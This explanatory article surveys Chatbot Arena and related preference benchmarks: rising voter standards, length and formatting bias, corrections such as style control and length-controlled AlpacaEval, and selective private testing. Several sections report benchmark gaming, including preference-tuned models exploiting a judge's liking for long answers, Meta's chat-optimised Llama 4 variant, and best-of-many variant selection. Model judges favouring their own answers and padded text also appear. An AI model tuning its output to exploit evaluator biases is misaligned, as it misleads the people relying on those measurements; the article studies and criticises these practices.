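and otherwise the voter picks the better answer or calls a tie. Suppose a voter would give the two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. With a standard of 5.5, the voter chooses A. If a year of using better models raises that standard to 7, the same voter rejects both answers, while still thinking A is the better one.

Harder questions explain only part of the rise. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts still left it at 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. Changes to the website didn't account for the rise.

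Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. People who started voting later were also harsher from the start, presumably because they had got used to better AI elsewhere. Each month's delay added 1.25 points to the chance that their first vote would be "both are bad". Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make people harsher, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

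The data identify voters by network address, which several people may share. Because the data contain no text, Chen and colleagues couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. They also can't tell whether people wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

Relative judgements were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a margin of error of about two points over the whole period. That share had fallen by as much as 9 points in the first months after May 2023, but those months had few votes and only a small set of early models. On this evidence, rising standards had little effect on the order of the models in 2024.

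They can still affect the gaps between scores. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose a model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and those votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the size of the drop in 2024. The model's overall win rate falls from 62% to 59%, and its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 66, even though it still wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

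Rising standards also make it misleading to compare rejection rates from different years. Across all battles, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. Someone who looked only at the rejection rate would conclude that AI had not improved. The best remedy seems to be keeping some unchanged models on the site and measuring how their rejection rates drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average rise in a given model's rejection rate fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

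### Close relatives and the one-score rule

The Bradley–Terry model's single score per language model also fails to predict votes between closely related models, such as the two sizes of Llama 3. Bakshi and colleagues found that these votes are generally more one-sided than the scores imply.

The economist Gerard Debreu gave an example in 1960 that explains why. Two recordings of the same piece of music share most of what a listener likes or dislikes, so the choice between them depends on a few details, and the slightly better recording wins most of the time. If the alternative is a different piece, personal taste matters far more and the result is less predictable. Two versions of one language model are like the two recordings because they share most of what a voter likes or dislikes.

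Thurstone's theory, in which each model's appeal varies around a fixed level, expresses the same idea mathematically. If two models' appeal tends to rise and fall together, much of that variation cancels out when a voter compares them, and a small difference in level decides more of the votes. Bakshi and colleagues therefore add a multiplier *k* to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k \, (s_i - s_j), \qquad k \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}} ,$$

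where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' variations and $\rho_0$ is the correlation for unrelated models. For unrelated models *k* is 1. For versions of the same model it was 1.37, which would turn a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

| Relationship | Multiplier, ties left out | Multiplier, ties as half wins | Share of votes that are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 44% |
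| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 43% |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | – |
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 | 35% |

The middle column follows Arena's own rule for ties. Related models tie more often, which pulls their win rates towards 50% and hides part of the effect. The estimate for versions is also rough, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76, because it comes from only 17 pairs of models. Votes from 2025 gave a lower multiplier, 1.24, but there were far fewer of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

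A correction for these effects moved the average model by only 2.2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The failure matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. The scores implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 direct votes between them in which the voter picked a winner.

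Bakshi and colleagues simulated the developer's options for comparing two versions. About 260 direct votes between the versions estimated the win rate to within roughly 3 points of its true value, and more votes would reduce the remaining noise. Votes against other models left a bias of about 2.5 points however many the developer collected.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, that removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader. The top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swapped places.

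Some votes affect a score much more than others. In a Bradley–Terry fit, how hard a vote pulls on a score depends on the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If a top model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up (0.95 against 0.05). Both decisive votes were losses by one of the GPT-4 previews to much weaker models. One prompt was about packaging Python code and the other about C++ projects for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times.

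Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's effect with a formula, because trying every possible pair of votes would have meant refitting the scores more than a billion times. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. The changes they report are therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order.

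| Votes from | Total votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Removals needed under interval ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | – |

The last column uses Arena's rule that models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Changing the set of first-place models usually takes more removals under this rule, but not always, because another model enters that set as soon as its interval touches theirs.

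The result sounds more alarming than it is. The two GPT-4 previews were almost tied, and in a near tie almost anything can change the order. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. The experiment is good evidence that readers should ignore tiny differences in score, which is what the intervals are for. It isn't evidence that the leaderboard as a whole is arbitrary. (Deliberate vote-rigging and developers' private testing of many versions are separate problems.)

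Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compared only six models of widely varying strength, which made a near tie for first place less likely. Removing Chatbot Arena's second-place model from the data raised the number of votes needed from 2 to 38, which suggests that the size of the lead matters a lot.

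### Arena in 2026

The site changed its name to LMArena and then, in January 2026, to Arena. It is now a company, and in October 2026 it announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $3.1 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, put Arena's total at 82 million votes by June 2026, with 10 million visitors a month. Sacra also notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively AI labs test and release models, so Arena has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Arena has published Arena-Rank, the software that computes the leaderboard, which makes some of its methods easier to check.

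Arena now has separate leaderboards for text, web development, images, video, documents and search, among others. It can also adjust its text rankings for length and formatting. Its biggest change in 2026 was to add measures that don't come from votes.

In July, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines votes with fact checks, which addresses the weakness its founders had found in 2024. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the process extracts web-verifiable claims from each answer and checks them one by one with several verifiers. By launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. A combined Bradley–Terry model gives the fact checks a default weight of 25%, enough to keep an inaccurate model from reaching the top.

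The 25% weight is a judgement about how much accuracy should matter, and a different weight could change the ranking. Arena also warns on its help page that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful. Still, including the checks seems like a clear improvement for factual questions, because more votes alone would not correct errors that most voters overlook.

Later in July, Arena added AutoEval, which gives a new model provisional scores until votes arrive. In September, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, so automatic scores that rely on such judges need checking against later votes.

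Arena also ranks agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Comparing two long pieces of work side by side would take a lot of effort, so each user works with one agent, which the site assigns at random. The first version of the ranking, as Arena describes it, averaged five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
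- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

For each measure, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with an even mix of all the models. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, since no model gets easier users or tasks except by chance. Arena updated the measures in November 2026.

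The first three measures depend on users' opinions of a single agent, so they resemble "both are bad" votes more than choices between two answers. If users' standards keep rising, an agent from last year will look worse than it used to, and a new one may look worse than it would have a year earlier. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, so most of the comparison is between agents that people used at about the same time, which should limit the problem.

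## Length and formatting: correcting rankings for style

In August 2024, the small and cheap GPT-4o mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude was the better model by anecdotal accounts. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, suspected that voters were rewarding long, neatly formatted answers, so it adjusted the scores for length and formatting. GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth.

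A similar correction for model judges had appeared a few months earlier. Both methods remove the advantage associated with long answers, but neither measures how much of that advantage came from better quality.

### Longer answers win more votes

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ranks models by having people compare two answers in the middle of a real conversation. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Part of that gap may exist because stronger models write more.

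*Search Arena* controlled for the strength of the models and still found that longer answers did better. Its length coefficient, which is positive when longer answers win more often than the models' scores predict, was 0.334 overall. It was only 0.156 for prompts that asked for a fact, perhaps because these often need only a short answer.

The same tendency appears in the data developers use for training. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. When they gave ten reward models terse, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4, all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the terse ones lowest.

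Votes and word counts alone can't distinguish good judgment from length bias, which means favouring length beyond what the content merits. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. One answer says to boil vinegar in it. A second adds how much vinegar to use, how long to wait and a reminder to rinse twice, which makes it longer and better. A third adds a paragraph on the history of kettles to the second, which makes it longer but no more useful. Voters who prefer the second answer to the first are judging well, while those who prefer the third to the second probably have a length bias. In both cases, the data would show only that the longer answer won.

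### More text or more information

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting an answer's quality into two parts. For an answer *z* to a prompt *x*, they assume that

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

*D* is "desirability", which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. *H* is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. *H* is measured by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt. The answer with the higher total quality wins the comparison.

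Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in different ways and judge them against its ordinary answers. When they told it to be illogical, inconsistent or toxic but kept the length about the same, these answers' win rate fell far below 50%. Repeating the same answer three times tripled the length without adding anything new, and the result also won less than half the time. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the verdict through the information it carries.

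The pasting test is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't judging answers by length alone. But entropy is a poor measure of usefulness, because irrelevant text, such as a history of kettles in an answer about descaling one, can also be hard to predict from the question. These experiments also show little about why people favour long answers, because they used a model as the judge.

The published version of the paper, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025), recommends comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This stops a model from winning just by writing longer answers, but it also removes any credit for extra information, which seems wrong when the user needed that information.

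### Arena's style control

Arena's correction keeps the original votes and changes the statistical model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds to the Bradley–Terry formula a term for each of four features of style: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. (Models produce the last three with markdown, a simple code for formatting text.) The formula becomes

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k , \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k^A - f_k^B}{f_k^A + f_k^B}\right).$$

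Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $f_k^A$ is the amount of feature *k* in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

A computer finds the scores and style coefficients that together best fit the votes. It can separate them because the same models meet many times, and A's answer is sometimes unusually long compared with B's. If A wins more often then, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The corrected leaderboard ranks the models by *s* alone.

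| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Correcting only for formatting would therefore also correct for some of the length effect.

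In an invented example, model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and A's answers are always longer by one unit of the length feature. LMSYS doesn't define how it normalises the feature, but a unit is probably one standard deviation, a typical difference in length between two answers.

1. A win rate of 55% gives log-odds of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201, a lead of 35 Elo-style points.
2. The length term accounts for 0.249 of the log-odds.
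3. The difference in scores is therefore 0.201 − 0.249 = −0.048.
4. That corresponds to a win rate of 48.8% at equal length, so A is now 8 points behind.

A loses its entire lead, and B ranks first. Between two equal models, the same difference in length would create a 43-point gap, which is much larger than the gaps often found between neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

The real ranking moved a good deal too. The table shows where some of the models stood in August 2024.

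| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Moves of one or two places mean little, because models with overlapping intervals share ranks, but Grok-2 mini's fall is hard to dismiss. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though length has the largest coefficient. A model's change in rank depends on its own style as well as on the coefficients, and Opus probably used less formatting than its rivals. On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

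### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a model answers 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the model's answer is better than a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The designers originally did not correct for length because people also tended to prefer longer answers. Once the test became a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise a model's score just by making its answers longer.

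Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression with three parts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

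$\Delta$ is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so making an already very long response longer has almost no further effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction, since the baseline may be much better at code than at poetry. Arena fits one length coefficient for all models, but here each model has its own, $\phi_{m,b}$. To obtain the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero, calculate the probability for every instruction and take the average.

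The correction was tested by asking models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: ordinary | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
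| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 percentage points. Correcting for length reduced that to about 10 points and almost eliminated the effect for Mixtral. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, either because some length bias remained or because its detailed answers really were better.

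The leaderboard also changed. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 rose 20 places, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The win rate of an open model by Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Many of the models that fell most were open models whose developers had trained them further on preferences, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that these models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

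Across 38 models, correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It is surprising because the Arena votes of the time were not corrected for style and also favored longer answers. The correction probably helped because GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, favored long answers more than voters did, or because developers had tuned their models to score well with it.

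The figure of 0.98 therefore shows that the corrected test predicts public votes well, but predicting votes may not be enough. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a silver standard because its voters may focus on surface features. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation.

### When longer answers are better

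Both corrections treat the whole length effect as something to remove, which LMSYS acknowledges is a problem. If a model works through a calculation step by step, its answer becomes longer and is also more likely to be right. Because longer answers win more often, the regression attributes the entire gain to length.

The length coefficient may overstate how much voters like length itself. It is estimated from occasions when a model's answer is longer than usual compared with its rival's, and those longer answers may also contain more useful information. If models instead write more when their answers are wrong, long answers will lose some votes for their errors, and the coefficient will understate how much voters like length.

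In the worked example, A led by 0.201 before the correction, and the regression subtracted 0.249 from that lead. A should stay ahead unless more than about four-fifths of that 0.249 is bias, which we can't determine from the votes.

Dubois and colleagues found an extreme version of the problem when they tried to game their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. This nearly useless output had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected win rate of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The final version of the method includes a penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

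The regression behind Scale AI's ranking includes loading time, because people tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason for longer, which Scale AI found helped on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and part of that drop may be lost credit for better answers.

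Experiments can separate length from content more cleanly, because the researcher decides what the extra words contain. Soumik (2026), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi's but is unrelated to it, gave five model judges two kinds of pairs:

- an answer and a padded version, about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts
- a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length

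A judge that favors length regardless of content should choose the longer text in both tests, while one that evaluates content should choose it only in the second. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one, in 88% to 100% of pairs, but they differed on padding. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the padded version minus the share for the original, so zero means no preference.

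| Judge | Preference for padding |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could both have positive length coefficients on ordinary answers, where extra length is often useful, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding. Applying the same correction to both judges would remove bias from Gemini's verdicts but also good judgement from Claude's. These are model judges from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't measure how human voters behave, but the design would work just as well with people.

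Another way to find out, which neither correction uses, is to have experts judge a sample of the same pairs and fit the same regression to their preferences. If the experts' length coefficient were 0.15 and they had no length bias of their own, only about 0.10 of the voters' 0.249 would count as bias. In the worked example, A would then keep a lead of about 18 points. *Search Arena* had three experts judge 100 of its pairs, and they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. But the researchers used those judgements only to check that people weren't voting at random, and 100 pairs are too few to estimate a length effect with any precision.

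### Effects that the corrections miss

A regression can adjust only for measured features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's correction to emoji and emotional tone. A language model labeled each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With all the style features in the regression, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length, which stayed at about 0.24. In the fully corrected ranking, Grok 3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

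That scale runs from hostile to cheerful. It doesn't measure how assertive an answer sounds, even though an assertive tone had made Hosking's crowd workers overlook factual errors. Users also sometimes ask for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them.

Citations are harder to correct for. In *Search Arena*, answers with more citations won more votes (a coefficient of 0.209), even when the citations were irrelevant. Adding the number of citations to the regression would remove this advantage, but it would also take credit away from models that cite their sources properly. Separating relevant citations from irrelevant ones requires reading the sources. *Search Arena* used a language model to do this for about 800 conversations, so its count of irrelevant citations also depends on how that model classified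 them.

Voters' style preferences also vary by setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search ranking again, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A coefficient estimated from one set of prompts may be wrong for another, as the halved length effect for factual questions also suggests.

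Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length, because being on the left doesn't make an answer any better, so the correction doesn't penalise quality. It is also easier, because the site can assign position at random but not length. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. People favoured the answer on the left in these votes, so Arena added a term for position to the regression. This is rare direct evidence that people have a position bias too, though the changelog doesn't give its size.

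In 2024, LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Voters in such a trial could see the same content with and without headings, which would at least measure how much the headings affect their votes.

### People and model judges on formatting

In a very small trial by Soumik, two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose, and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%.

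With only 60 human judgements, 57% could easily be chance, and the true rate could be as high as 70%. The model judges with the strongest preference for formatting clearly favoured it more than these two people did, but those with the weakest preference may not have. Two people also can't represent millions of voters. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that model judges simply share human preferences about formatting. Asking the model judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding reduced their preference for markdown, but didn't remove it.

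Showing a model judge two answers at once may strengthen such preferences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that model judges favored wordy and authoritative answers more strongly when comparing two answers than when scoring each one separately. Similarly, in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, superficial rewriting changed far more pairwise verdicts than separate scores.

A plausible explanation is that differences in length or tone are obvious when a judge sees two answers side by side, while a judge that sees one answer can rely only on the content and the instructions. Separate scoring isn't better in every respect, however. Jeong and colleagues had their judges reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This reduced the bias on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is often the more attractive one, and also beat separate scoring on MT-Bench.

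It is unclear whether people make the same mistake. Professional translators marked shared errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side, but they had been told to look for errors, which visitors to Chatbot Arena are not told to do.

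## Models selected or trained to win votes: Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Long, neatly formatted answers can win extra votes even if developers didn't plan it. But a high place on Arena brings publicity, which gives developers a reason to choose or train models for whatever voters like. In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score from a special version of its new model, Llama 4. The same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, and withdrew it within days.

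### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it wasn't the one people could download.

Within two days, testers reported that Maverick did much better on Arena than elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were consistently longer and more formatted than usual, with frequent emoji. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the released version as more concise and less expressive. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd on Arena.

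Arena's correction for length and formatting had moved the experimental version from second to fifth, so those features probably explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions. The correction didn't cover emoji or tone. The experimental version may also have given better answers in some conversations, but the ranks alone can't show whether it did.

The released version of Maverick may have been stronger than its 32nd-place ranking suggests. The Decoder notes that many models had almost the same score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index of seven standard tests, Maverick scored slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point below GPT-4o.

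Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also promised to tighten its rules.

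Meta's head of generative AI denied a different accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

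The score was misleading because nobody could download the model that received it, though the votes may well have accurately reflected what visitors liked.

### Testing in private and publishing the best

Meta had tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025, asking the models who had trained them in order to identify the developers of unreleased models. They traced 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for questions about images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves and 14 gave no usable answer.

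Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

Arena gave developers the results of these tests privately. A developer could therefore test ten variants and release only the one with the highest score, without the public learning how the other nine had done. This would raise the published score even if all ten were identical.

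Each identical variant has the same true score, but it collects different votes, so the measured scores scatter around the truth. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one measured score is below *x*. The best of *N* scores is below *x* only if all *N* are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. On average, the best score therefore exceeds a typical one by

$$E[\text{best}] - E[\text{one}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx .$$

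Raising a probability between 0 and 1 to the power *N* makes it smaller, so the result is positive whenever the scores contain any noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten scores will average 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo-style points, so with *n* votes and no ties, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points.

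| Identical variants tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The first few variants bring most of the benefit. Going from 10 to 20 adds only a third of a standard error.

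Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap was within the expected noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, and the scores of two equally strong models with that much error would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who saw both scores could still publish the higher one.

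The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

### Luck and real differences

Choosing the best of several different variants has two effects. It picks out a lucky score, as before, but it also picks out a model that voters really prefer. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the noise has a standard error of $\sigma$, then luck accounts for this share of the winner's lead over the average variant:

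$$\text{share due to luck} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2} .$$

The next table compares ten identical variants with ten whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each variant has 3,000 votes.

| | Identical variants | Different variants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best over the average | 10 points | 32 points |
| Part due to luck | 10 points | 3 points |
| Part due to a real difference | 0 points | 29 points |

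This helps explain a dispute over the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper's summary reports that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but its main text gives a gain of about 50 points from twenty. Arena had objected to a 100-point claim and said it was working with the researchers on corrections, so the larger figure may be left over from an earlier version.

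Neither gain could come from luck alone if each variant had thousands of votes. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27. After 3,000 votes, luck alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, likewise objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants.

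Arena ran a simulation with identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The first table shows a gain of 14 points, but it assumes no ties. If about a third of the votes are ties, the noise shrinks and the expected gain falls to between 11 and 12 points, which is consistent with Arena's result.

This 11-point effect can matter near the top of the leaderboard, although Arena calls it minimal. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that people already treat differences of 5 to 20 points as important.

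Arena also argues that the gain from real differences is legitimate, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if "best" means the model that voters like most. But the variants might differ mainly in how long their answers are or how many emoji they use. Fresh votes would remove the gain from luck, but not any gain from voters' bias towards long answers or emoji.

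Private testing also favours companies that do more of it. Suppose company B's models are on average 20 points better than company A's, but B enters only one, while A tests ten variants that differ as much as those in the table. A's best variant would be expected to score 32 points above A's average, and so 12 points above B's entry.

Arena replied that every developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, though some were part of the experiment. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew they could test several.

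### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy, while Arena said it had published the rules in March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) did cover unreleased models. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly say that developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules evidently hadn't made this clear. LMSYS had also promised to release some of the votes on models that never reached the leaderboard, under the label "anonymous". But Singh and colleagues found that the public data sets left out private battles, which made it hard for outsiders to see how much private testing there was.

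In its reply, Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies this to any model that Arena first tested anonymously, but doesn't say how many new votes are enough. New votes only partly correct a lucky score if the old votes still count. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones cuts an 11-point gain from luck to about 7 points.

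The 2026 policy also deals with the Llama 4 problem. Arena can now list a model shortly before its public release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tested and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. Developers can still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Willison objects that this encourages gaming and hides useful information about how well developers are doing. Publishing the number of variants tested beside each score would be a modest improvement, since readers could then estimate how much of the score might be due to luck.

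### Training on Arena's prompts

Private tests also give developers data. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends the model, so testing more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

Visitors' prompts are harder to train for than a fixed test, but some recur. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

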